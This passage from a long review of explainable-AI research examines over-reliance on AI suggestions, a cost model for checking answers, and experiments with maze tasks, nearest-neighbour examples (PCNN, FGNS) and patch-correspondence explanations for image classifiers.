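| Hard maze, written directions, AI wrong 20% of the time | **2.0** | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Easy maze, highlighted path, AI wrong 20% of the time | 2.0 | **0.25** | 0.3 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, AI wrong 2% of the time | **0.2** | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The highlighted path prevents over-reliance only in the first situation. With written directions, the person is better off accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. In the easy maze, the person catches the errors without any explanation.

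In the last situation, checking is as quick as before, but the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Checking a hard maze with a highlighted path is worthwhile only if *L* is greater than *s* + *v*/*e*. This threshold is 7.5 minutes when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and 30 minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. People who stop checking a very accurate AI may therefore be acting sensibly by their own standards, even if their employer or the public would want them to catch the remaining errors.

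The benefit of checking also depends on how reliable the check is. If the highlighted path exposes only half of the errors, the average loss from checking a hard maze is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10) = 2 minutes, which is no better than accepting the answer unchecked.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the model to reinterpret earlier results. They suggest that highlights saved little work in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were so easy to judge, and that the written arguments for the LSAT questions were too complicated to make checking easier.

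Designers can also discourage blind acceptance by making it take more time or effort. Cognitive forcing does this, for example by making people wait for the AI's advice or commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people in that experiment also relied less on correct predictions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect.

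### Testing the model with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran their own experiments with mazes, whose difficulty they could control. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was the true exit, and measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit to crowd workers and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored in pilot studies. When the suggestion was wrong, the path that came with it always went through a wall.

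Participants practised first alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct. During the test they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. A person who guessed at random would accept 25% of the wrong suggestions.

A total of 731 people took part in five studies, some of which reused data from earlier ones:

- Study 1 varied the difficulty of the task. Of its 340 participants, half saw only the AI's suggestion and half also saw a highlighted path. Within each half, 85 people solved easy and medium mazes and 85 solved hard ones.
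- Study 2 made the explanation harder to check. It added 170 people who got written directions beside the maze, and compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths in Study 1.
- Study 3 made errors easier to see. For 16 new participants the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue from that point on. All had hard mazes.
- Study 4 varied the reward. Each of its 114 participants earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, again on hard mazes.
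- Study 5 measured how much pay 76 people would give up to have an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report the differences in over-reliance as coefficients of a Bayesian statistical model, not in percentage points. In the table, a positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first. A difference is reasonably clear if its interval excludes zero.

| Mazes | Comparison | Difference | 95% credible interval |
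|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Suggestion only vs highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Suggestion only vs highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | Suggestion only vs highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written directions vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written directions vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard | Suggestion only vs path that stops at the wall | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
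| Hard | Highlighted path vs path that stops at the wall | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
| Hard | Bonus of $0.01 vs $0.50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Hard, with bonuses | Suggestion only vs highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The coefficients are probably log-odds. If so, a difference of 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. A person who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 15% with it.

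The results mostly fit the model. When people saw only the suggestion, they over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path clearly reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no detectable difference in easy ones. The model also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, but there was not enough evidence of one. Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people who got them over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. The larger bonus also reduced over-reliance.

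None of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to follow an AI that they know to be wrong, though they caution that the group was small. They recruited it after the other groups and had not registered a hypothesis in advance. The design also needs software that detects when a path crosses a wall, and such software could withhold the answer instead. The result is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to reject an obvious error than of a practical way to find errors.

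In Study 5, people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The study adjusted the second offer after each choice to find the amount at which people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions (95% interval 10 to 28). They most valued the explanations that saved the most work, as the model predicts, but the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

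The gain on hard mazes is unlikely to come from people becoming more suspicious of all the AI's suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people rejected correct suggestions, but in an exploratory analysis overall accuracy on these mazes also rose. Because the AI gave four correct suggestions for every wrong one, a large increase in rejections of correct suggestions would have lowered accuracy. The studies do not directly establish complementary performance, because no group took the test without the AI, but Fok and Weld still count the maze task among their five successes.

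The result is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because the explanations were perfect. The path always went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong, and never when it was right. A real system might name the right exit but draw a faulty path to it, and people who had learned to reject every faulty path would then reject a correct answer. On other tasks, a model's wrong answers often come with explanations that look sound. The maze results show that people will use a quick and reliable check when they have one, but not how often real explanations provide it.

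Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the answer highlighted. They registered both in advance, then stopped them early because the effects did not appear to be large, and did not report the results. They suspect that the version meant to be hard, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy. At least 17 of 57 people in one group wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. Their suspicion is plausible, but the model can be tested only if someone measures how much effort a task takes before seeing the results. Researchers who judge the effort afterward can explain almost any failure by saying that the explanations saved too little of it.

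In pilot studies, the results also changed when the researchers made small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar, giving the AI a name or stating its accuracy. The participants were crowd workers who earned $4 for about 20 minutes, and some enjoyed the mazes, so the balance between the effort and the benefits of checking an answer may be very different in a hospital or a court.

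### Questions to ask about a new task

In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Vasconcelos observes that developers have few explanation techniques that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand. A designer can find out whether a particular task allows one by asking these questions, most of which need only a small pilot study:

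- **How long does it take to solve the task, and how long to check an answer?** Time a few people doing each. Measure correct and wrong answers separately, because confirming a correct answer may take seconds while establishing that an answer is wrong takes as long as solving the task.
- **Do the model's real errors look wrong?** Collect 20 or 30 wrong predictions with their explanations and see how many of them people can identify. Invented errors are a poor substitute, since their flaws may be easier to see.
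- **Which kinds of error leave nothing to check?** If the model can wrongly report that something is absent, such as a tumour or a relevant contract clause, an explanation that points to what it found will not expose the mistake.
- **Does the task require a comparison?** If people must pick the best or most likely option, they need comparable evidence about the alternatives.
- **Does the available information determine the answer?** If not, the designer should decide which part people can check, such as whether the input data are correct, and should not expect them to catch the rest.
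- **Do the users know enough to recognise a correct answer?** A check that a specialist makes in seconds may be impossible for a beginner, so the people in the pilot should resemble the eventual users.
- **What do users gain by catching an error, and do they have time to look for one?** Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. When the model is rarely wrong, users may need a stronger incentive to check, or the designer may have to direct their checks to the cases where errors are most likely or most costly.

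## Showing similar labelled examples

Someone who cannot name a bird can usually still see whether two birds look alike. Nearest-neighbour explanations therefore show the input beside a few labelled training examples that the model represents as most similar to it, so that the person can judge the prediction by comparing pictures. These examples give the person known labels to check against, whereas a heat map only marks parts of the input.

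### How to find the examples

An image classifier turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers from one of its last layers. Pictures that the classifier treats as alike get similar embeddings. To find the nearest neighbours of a new picture, a program does the following:

1. It runs every labelled training picture through the classifier and stores the embedding. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, an embedding can have 2,048 numbers.
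2. It computes the embedding of the new picture in the same way.
3. It calculates the cosine distance between the new embedding *u* and each stored embedding *v*, which is 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).
4. It sorts the training pictures by this distance and shows the closest few with their labels.

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings, not on their lengths. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the new picture's embedding was (3, 4). A training picture at (6, 8) would have a cosine distance of 0, because both embeddings point in the same direction, and one at (4, 3) would have a distance of 0.04. Straight-line distance reverses this order, since (6, 8) is 5 units away and (4, 3) is about 1.4 units away. The choice of distance can therefore change which examples people see.

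"Similar" here means similar according to the classifier. For a husky in snow, the classifier that had learned to label snowy pictures "wolf" would probably retrieve wolves in snow because of the snow. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours of wrongly labelled cases because they often suggest how to choose a better embedding or distance.

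### Examples that decide the label and examples found afterwards

A *k*-nearest-neighbour (*k*-NN) classifier bases its label entirely on the examples. It finds the *k* closest training pictures, for instance 20, and outputs the most common label among them. People who see all 20 can see how close the vote was, and an 11-to-9 result deserves more suspicion than a unanimous one.

A neural network computes its label from learned weights, and a separate search finds similar examples afterwards, so these examples don't show how the network reached its answer. Designers who want examples that do show this can switch to *k*-NN, which is often only slightly less accurate. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a vote among 20 neighbours was right on 85.5% of bird pictures, 85.6% of dog pictures and 87.5% of car pictures, compared with 85.9%, 85.8% and 89.7% for ResNet-50 networks.

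For catching errors, which classes the search covers probably matters more than whether the network used the examples. An example can expose a wrong label even if the network never used it, just as a path drawn through a maze can prove the AI's answer however the AI found it. If the search covers all classes, some neighbours may carry a different label from the prediction, which is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. If it covers only the predicted class, every example carries the predicted label even when the prediction is wrong, so the person can find the error only by noticing that the pictures differ from the one being classified.

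The method also works on tables. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses AI models as stand-ins for human participants, presents each census record with its two nearest neighbours and gives each neighbour's true label and the AI's prediction. A person could then see when the AI was wrong about a very similar case. But classifiers are often almost perfect on their training data, so this display is informative only if the neighbours come from data the model did not train on.

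### Heat maps and examples on everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest examples with heat maps. The 320 participants, recruited online, saw pictures with a label from ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and had to say whether the label was correct. Half judged pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, and the others judged pictures of 120 dog breeds.

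Every participant saw the label and the classifier's confidence. One group in each half saw nothing more, and each of the others saw one kind of explanation:

- a heat map from GradCAM, which calculates the importance of image regions from the network's internal activity;
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score for the predicted label high;
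- a heat map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that ignores the classifier;
- the three training pictures from the predicted class that were closest to the input.

Before each question, all groups also read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three ordinary pictures of it, so the experiment tests whether *similar* examples help more than arbitrary ones.

In each half, the researchers drew on 150 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 it had labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial pictures. An adversarial picture contains small, hard-to-notice changes that cause the classifier to label it wrongly. About two-thirds of all labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

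In the table, accuracy covers all the pictures, while error detection and false rejection cover only the natural ones.

| Explanation | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: error detection | ImageNet: false rejection | Dogs: accuracy | Dogs: error detection | Dogs: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 60.8% | 14.4% | 61.7% | 41.7% | 24.9% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 59.4% | 10.9% | 60.6% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
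| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 60.3% | 13.3% | 56.7% | 32.5% | 21.0% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 60.4% | 16.2% | 61.7% | 46.2% | 28.8% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 63.3% | 10.7% | 57.2% | 33.0% | 20.4% |

On ImageNet, people shown examples had the highest accuracy. They did better than people shown GradCAM or the eye-catching-object map by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers do not report a significant difference from the group without an explanation. People shown examples rejected slightly more wrong labels and slightly fewer correct ones, which raised *d′*, the measure of how well they told the two apart, from about 1.3 to 1.6.

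The improvement in error detection came from the errors the classifier was least sure about. When its confidence in a wrong label was below 30%, people who saw examples rejected 88.6% of these labels, while people who saw no explanation rejected 78.6%. When its confidence was between 40% and 60%, people who saw examples did worse (55.0% against 59.2%), and when it was above 80%, they did about as well (44.8% against 43.2%). A rule that sends every low-confidence prediction to a second reviewer might catch many of the same errors.

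Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen attribute the gain to pictures that clearly didn't match the examples. For instance, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", but even the most similar lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The researchers suspect that such mismatches also helped with some of the adversarial ImageNet pictures, where people with examples rejected 75.1% of the labels, about four points more than people without an explanation. All of these labels were wrong, so people with examples could also have scored higher by being more suspicious of every label. This is unlikely, because on natural ImageNet pictures they accepted slightly more labels overall than people without an explanation.

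On dogs, people who saw the examples rejected only 33.0% of wrong labels, compared with 41.7% in the group without an explanation. Extremal Perturbation maps had almost the same effect, and both groups were significantly less accurate than the group without an explanation. The maps often marked a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguishes breeds, and the examples often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the right one. GradCAM maps made little difference. People who saw the eye-catching-object maps caught the most errors, but only because they rejected more labels of every kind. Their *d′* was about 0.46, compared with 0.47 in the group without an explanation.

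On dogs, people shown examples caught fewer errors at every level of confidence, but examples still appear helpful if one looks only at estimated real-world accuracy. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen estimated this accuracy by reweighting the results for natural pictures by how often each kind of picture occurs in the full collection. By this estimate, people with examples would be right 82.9% of the time and people without an explanation 76.5%. An automatic rule that accepts a label when the classifier's confidence is at least 50% would be right 81.1% of the time.

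This happened because the examples made people more likely to accept correct labels, and most labels were correct. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog pictures correctly and with high confidence. People with examples accepted 97.5% of these labels, compared with 86.7% in the group without an explanation. That difference alone adds 7.7 points to their estimated accuracy, more than the whole gain of 6.4 points.

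The researchers also gave the ImageNet task to 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. No expert did the task without an explanation. The experts specialised in AI, so the result does not show how examples would affect people who know the subject of the pictures.

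### Why examples from the predicted class mislead

When a classifier confuses two similar classes, the closest examples from the wrong class tend to look like the input. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues describe an elegant tern, a seabird, that a classifier labels "Caspian tern". The person is shown the Caspian terns in the training data that most resemble this bird. They all look right, so the person accepts the label without learning that elegant terns resemble it even more.

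The search makes the problem worse in two ways. It picks the most similar pictures from about 30 of each species, so the person sees the pictures that make the prediction most convincing rather than typical ones. It also measures similarity with embeddings from a bird classifier. If these embeddings do not capture the difference between the two terns, the search cannot use that difference to choose pictures.

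Like the fretboard in the guitar photograph, the examples are also evidence for only one option, and the display leaves out the alternatives.

### Adding examples from the runner-up classes

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues proposed probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN) to fill this gap. PCNN shows the closest example from each of the classifier's five most probable classes, labelled with the class name, instead of five examples from the predicted class. For the elegant tern, these classes are Caspian tern, elegant tern, least tern, Forster's tern and Arctic tern. The person still has to say whether the bird is a Caspian tern, but can now see that another species fits better.

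The researchers used the same idea to improve the classifier. They trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate the probability that two pictures show the same species. Its training pairs included the closest pictures from other probable species, so it had to learn fine distinctions. The system compares the input with the closest example from each of the ten most probable species and multiplies each comparator score by the classifier's confidence in that species.

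In the tern example, the classifier gave "Caspian tern" 64% and "elegant tern" 31%. The comparator scored their examples 0.33 and 0.99. The system multiplies the two scores for each label, which gives 0.64 × 0.33 = 0.21 for "Caspian tern" and 0.31 × 0.99 = 0.31 for "elegant tern", so it changes the label to "elegant tern". Reranking labels this way raised accuracy on the bird pictures from 85.8% to 88.6%.

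For the experiment with people, the researchers took 300 bird pictures that the improved system had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly. They recruited volunteers from their own institution who had no special knowledge of birds. Of these, 33 saw five examples from the predicted species and 27 saw PCNN explanations. Each volunteer judged 30 pictures.

The first three columns of numbers below are their results. The last two show accuracy recalculated from the same rates, first for an equal mix of correct and wrong labels and then for the system's actual error rate of 11.4%.

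| Examples from | Error detection | False rejection | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy, 50% wrong | Accuracy, 11.4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 22.3% | 9.0% | 54.6% | 56.6% | 83% |
| Five most probable species | 49.3% | 20.2% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 76% |

People with PCNN caught more than twice as many errors. The researchers report no significance test, but the 27-point gap is about six times its standard error, estimated from the spread between participants, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reported ten-point gain in accuracy is slightly too large, because the group with examples from one species happened to see more wrong labels (53% against 50%). If both groups had seen the same share, the gain would be about eight points.

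Much of the improvement in error detection comes from people being more willing to reject labels. The criterion *c*, which is lower when people reject more readily, fell from about 1.05 to 0.43. Sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, rose from about 0.58 to 0.82. If the first group had rejected as many correct labels as the second but kept the same *d′*, it would have caught about 40% of the errors. By this rough calculation, 18 of the 27 percentage points of improvement come from more rejection and 9 from better judgement.

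At these rates, PCNN improves accuracy only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. At the system's own error rate, people using PCNN would be right less often than people shown examples from the predicted species, and both groups would do worse than the system alone. PCNN may still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, or where another method has already selected the doubtful cases.

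The researchers repeated the comparison with dog breeds. Their slides, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, report that people's overall accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.2% and that people were again better at identifying errors.

Neither comparison shows how much the pictures contributed. The PCNN display also named four alternatives, and the names alone might have made people more doubtful. Adding a group that saw only the names and another that saw no explanation would have separated the effect of the pictures from that of the names.

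### Choosing typical examples

A different remedy keeps all the examples in the predicted class but chooses typical ones. If the label is wrong, the input should look out of place among typical members of the class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India. Their method, FGNS, prepares each class in advance:

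1. LIME finds the image regions that influenced the classifier most in each of 1,000 training pictures from the class, and the method keeps the regions that recur.
2. A second attribution method, SAGE, estimates how much each remaining region matters across the class. The method drops those that matter little.
3. The method groups the remaining regions by shape, keeps the most important one from each of seven groups, and removes near-duplicates.
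4. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all its training pictures.

When the classifier outputs a label, FGNS scores each training picture of that class by how much it differs from the prototype within the important regions. For a training picture *N*, a prototype *P* and regions *M*ᵢ, the score is the sum over the regions of ‖*M*ᵢ ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖², where ⊙ means only the pixels inside the region count. The person sees the three pictures with the lowest scores.

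This formula does not include the input. If FGNS ranks the whole class, as Ford and Keane describe, it shows the same three examples for every input with the same predicted label. The examples are then more like a small reference chart for the digit than a set of nearest neighbours. This description fits measurements on 100 test pictures, where the FGNS examples were farther from the input than ordinary *k*-NN examples (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

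In the experiment, 98 people judged 36 digits, half of them with a wrong label. One group saw three FGNS examples for each digit, and the other saw three examples from a *k*-NN method that weights the network's features by their importance for the label. Participants rated the correctness of each label on a five-point scale.

| Measure | *k*-NN examples | FGNS examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
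| Average rating of correct labels (higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of right judgements, all labels | 65% | 70% |
| Share of mistaken judgements, all labels | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Ford and Keane conclude that FGNS significantly improved people's ability to identify errors, and the ratings support this. People with FGNS rated wrong labels lower than people without it did, but rated correct labels almost the same. The effect differed significantly between wrong and correct labels (*p* = 0.003). This pattern fits better judgement, since general suspicion would have lowered both ratings.

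The figures for right and mistaken judgements are weaker evidence, because they combine wrong and correct labels. Ford and Keane found that people with FGNS judged significantly more accurately overall (*p* = 0.008), but this does not show on which labels they improved. Ford and Keane do not report what share of the wrong labels people rejected, and it cannot be calculated from their figures. If accuracy on correct labels did not change, as the ratings suggest, the five-point gain over all 36 digits would mean a gain of about ten points on the 18 with wrong labels.

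People with FGNS were also about 18% faster (*p* = 0.028), so their improvement did not come from spending more time. But they did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more.

The study had no group without examples, so it shows only that one way of choosing examples was better than another. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 100 participants rather than 98, though such a small discrepancy would hardly change the results. Ford and Keane caution that the digits are clean and centred. A pixel-by-pixel median makes a recognisable digit, but would make little sense for birds photographed in different poses.

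### How many examples to show, and from which classes

The experiments used three or five examples, and none varied the number to see how many help people most. When the examples come from several classes, a designer can at least calculate how often the correct class would be among them. The following table shows the percentage of each classifier's errors for which this is true, calculated from figures that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues give for their original classifiers.

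| Most probable classes shown | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 62% | 63% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| 5 | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 94% |

If the display showed only the predicted class and one runner-up, it would omit the correct species for about half of the errors on birds. Ten classes would cover most errors but take longer to compare, and each additional class gives a person another chance to see a false resemblance and reject a correct label. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues chose five classes to keep the display readable.

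The number of species shown could vary from case to case. On the bird pictures, only about 2.5 species on average had a probability of at least 1%, and the system's accuracy hardly fell when it compared the input with those alone. A display with the same cut-off would show several species when the classifier's confidence is low and only one when it is very high, which might lead people to reject fewer correct predictions. But when the classifier is confidently wrong, people would again see examples from the wrong class only. None of these studies tested such a display with people.

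Examples from the predicted class may be enough when the main aim is to confirm correct predictions quickly. The dog-breed results show that this benefit can be large, but that people may catch fewer errors as a result. To help people catch errors, the designer should include examples from the runner-up classes, or at least choose typical examples. The examples' labels also need checking, because a wrong label could make a person reject a correct prediction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues found identical cars with different labels in their car dataset.

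How much users know about the subject affects all of these choices. Examples can teach people what a class looks like, which is why they could help with a script that participants did not know, but people must also be able to tell which differences matter. Participants in the ImageNet experiment could see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's colours, while the dog-breed participants often could not tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter. Participants also said before each question whether they knew the predicted class. With examples, they were right on 76% of the ImageNet classes they knew and 74% of those they did not, and on dogs they did no better with breeds they knew. Having heard of a breed is evidently not enough to distinguish it from a similar one. People also have to know whether to look at the ears, the muzzle or the chest markings, and three photographs of whole dogs do not show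 which.

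## Linking image patches to patches of the examples

A correspondence explanation places labelled training pictures beside the input, as a nearest-neighbour explanation does, but also draws boxes that link patches of the input to the matching patches of each example. Someone who doubts the label "olive-sided flycatcher" can then compare the bird's head and wings with those in the examples.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two systems that link image patches to patches of the examples, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. In the paper's experiment on birds, people who saw boxes around the linked patches caught more of the wrong labels than people with any other display. They also rejected more of the correct labels, so whether the boxes help overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

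### How the systems choose a label

Both systems start from an ordinary nearest-neighbour search and re-rank its results:

1. A search by whole-picture similarity shortlists the 50 training pictures closest to the input.
2. The system divides the input and each shortlisted picture into a grid of 7 × 7 = 49 patches. ResNet-50 computes an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each patch.
3. The system gives each shortlisted picture a new score that depends on only five pairs of patches. Each pair links one patch of the input to one patch of the training picture.
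4. It re-ranks the 50 pictures by this score and keeps the top 20.
5. It outputs the most common class among the 20 as the label. The share of the 20 that belong to this class is the confidence, so 9 pictures out of 20 give 45%.
6. It displays the five highest-ranked pictures from the predicted class, or all of them if there are fewer than five, and marks the five pairs of patches in each.

Comparing patches can prevent errors caused by the background. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex "parachute", because pictures of parachutes also show clouds in a blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly patches of the animal and labelled the photograph correctly. It could do so only because the first search had put some ibexes among the 50 shortlisted pictures. Re-ranking cannot add a class that is missing from the shortlist.

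Both systems also estimate how important each patch is, because five matching pairs of sky patches would be poor evidence about an animal. They compare the patch's embedding with that of the entire other picture and treat more similar patches as more important.

### Two ways to pair the patches

EMD-Corr uses the similarity between patches to pair them. It first computes the cosine distance between every patch of the input and every patch of the training picture, for 49 × 49 = 2,401 distances. It then applies optimal transport, which finds how to move material from one set of places to another with the least total distance moved. Each input patch holds material equal to its importance, and each patch of the training picture has room for an amount equal to its own importance. The cosine distances serve as the distances between places, so material tends to move between patches that look alike.

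Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance between input patch *i* and training patch *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ the amount moved between them, called the flow. The amounts in each picture add up to 1. EMD-Corr looks for the flows that minimise the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ × *f*ᵢⱼ over all pairs. This minimum is the earth mover's distance, or EMD. EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs with the largest flows and adds up *d*ᵢⱼ × *f*ᵢⱼ for those five alone. Training pictures with lower sums rank higher.

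Suppose each picture has only two patches, one of a bird and one of sky. The bird has an importance of 0.7 in the input and 0.6 in the training picture, and the sky has 0.3 and 0.4. The distance is 0.1 between the two birds, 0.2 between the two skies and 0.9 between a bird and a sky. The best plan minimizes the importance moved times the distance, summed over all pairs of patches. It moves 0.6 from bird to bird, 0.3 from sky to sky and the remaining 0.1 from bird to sky. The two largest flows therefore link bird with bird and sky with sky.

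CHM-Corr pairs the patches before calculating their similarities. A separate network, Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM), finds one partner in the training picture for each of the 49 input patches. It favours matches that imply similar shifts in the object's position and similar changes in its size, so the layout of the object matters as well as the look of each patch. CHM-Corr then drops the input patches whose importance is below 0.55, computes the cosine similarity of each remaining pair and adds up the five highest values. Training pictures with higher totals rank higher.

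Both methods are slow. On one graphics processor, re-ranking took about 2 seconds per picture with EMD-Corr and 7 to 11 seconds with CHM-Corr, while ResNet-50 classified a picture in about 0.01 seconds.

### Why the display has five pairs

In preliminary experiments, displays with 9, 16 or 25 pairs were too crowded to interpret, and displays with three pairs gave people too little information. Five is also the most common number in displays of nearest neighbours.

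Using five patch pairs instead of all 2,401 lowered EMD-Corr's accuracy on the bird pictures only slightly, from 85.42% to 84.98%. ResNet-50 was right on 85.83% of the pictures and CHM-Corr on 83.27%.

However, the five pairs may not cover the parts that a birdwatcher would check. The patches CHM-Corr chooses sometimes lie in the background, where they can help the classifier but give a person nothing useful to compare. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also built a version that used five body parts from bird identification guides, such as the beak and tail, but its accuracy was only 81.54%.

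### The experiment on birds

The researchers tested six displays, each with about 60 people on bird species and about 60 on everyday objects from ImageNet. Each participant saw 30 pictures with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether each label was correct. For each classifier, the researchers drew 300 pictures with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones, so about half of the labels participants saw were wrong.

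One group saw only ResNet-50's label and confidence. Another also saw up to five examples from an ordinary *k*-NN classifier. Two groups saw the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr explanations, and two more saw the same kind of examples with the boxes hidden. Before each bird, every group saw six ordinary pictures of the predicted species, so even the group without an explanation could make a comparison.

Participants recruited online had to pass a short test without a mistake, and the researchers excluded people who then scored 55% or less in the main task. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove some who found the display confusing.

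The table shows the results for birds. The paper reports the accuracies and some of the rates, and the other rates are calculated from how often each group rejected labels overall. For example, people with *k*-NN examples rejected 33.22% of wrong labels and 18.47% of all labels. Since half of the labels were wrong, they must have rejected 2 × 18.47 − 33.22 = 3.72% of the correct ones. The last three columns are also calculated.

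| Display | Accuracy in the study | Error detection | False rejection | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy, 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50% | 41.22% | 10.13% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 83% |
| *k*-NN examples | 64.75% | 33.22% | 3.72% | 1.35 | 1.11 | 87% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 1.09 | 0.92 | 84% |
| EMD-Corr | 67.64% | 50.3% | 15.06% | 1.04 | 0.51 | 80% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 | 0.87 | 85% |
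| CHM-Corr | 69.72% | 53.45% | 14.01% | 1.17 | 0.50 | 81% |

People shown CHM-Corr explanations rejected more than half of the wrong labels, while people shown *k*-NN examples rejected a third. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen report that both groups shown boxes were significantly more accurate than every group without them.

### How much of the gain is better judgement

The fairest comparison is between CHM-Corr with and without its boxes, because both groups judged labels from the same classifier. The boxes raised error detection by about 15 percentage points and false rejection by about 7. Sensitivity, *d′*, was about 1.17 in both groups, so there is no sign that the boxes helped people tell wrong labels from correct ones. The criterion *c* was 0.87 without the boxes and 0.50 with them, so people who saw the boxes were more willing to reject any label. The boxes of EMD-Corr had the same effect.

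Rejecting more labels was enough to raise accuracy in this experiment, because half of the labels were wrong and people who saw no boxes rejected less than a quarter of all labels.

In ordinary use, these classifiers mislabel between 14% and 17% of bird pictures. If 15% of the labels were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those with CHM-Corr would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 85% if they accepted every label. Only people with *k*-NN examples would do better than accepting every label, at about 87%, because they hardly ever rejected a correct one. By the same calculation, people do better with CHM-Corr than with no explanation only when more than about 24% of the labels are wrong, and better than with CHM-Corr's examples shown without boxes only when more than about 31% are wrong.

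These figures are rough. The three groups, shown no explanation, *k*-NN examples or CHM-Corr, judged different pictures with labels from different classifiers, and one classifier's errors may be easier to spot than another's. The difference in *d′* between *k*-NN examples and CHM-Corr could be due to chance. Even the comparison with hidden boxes has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the boxes could have improved people's judgement slightly.

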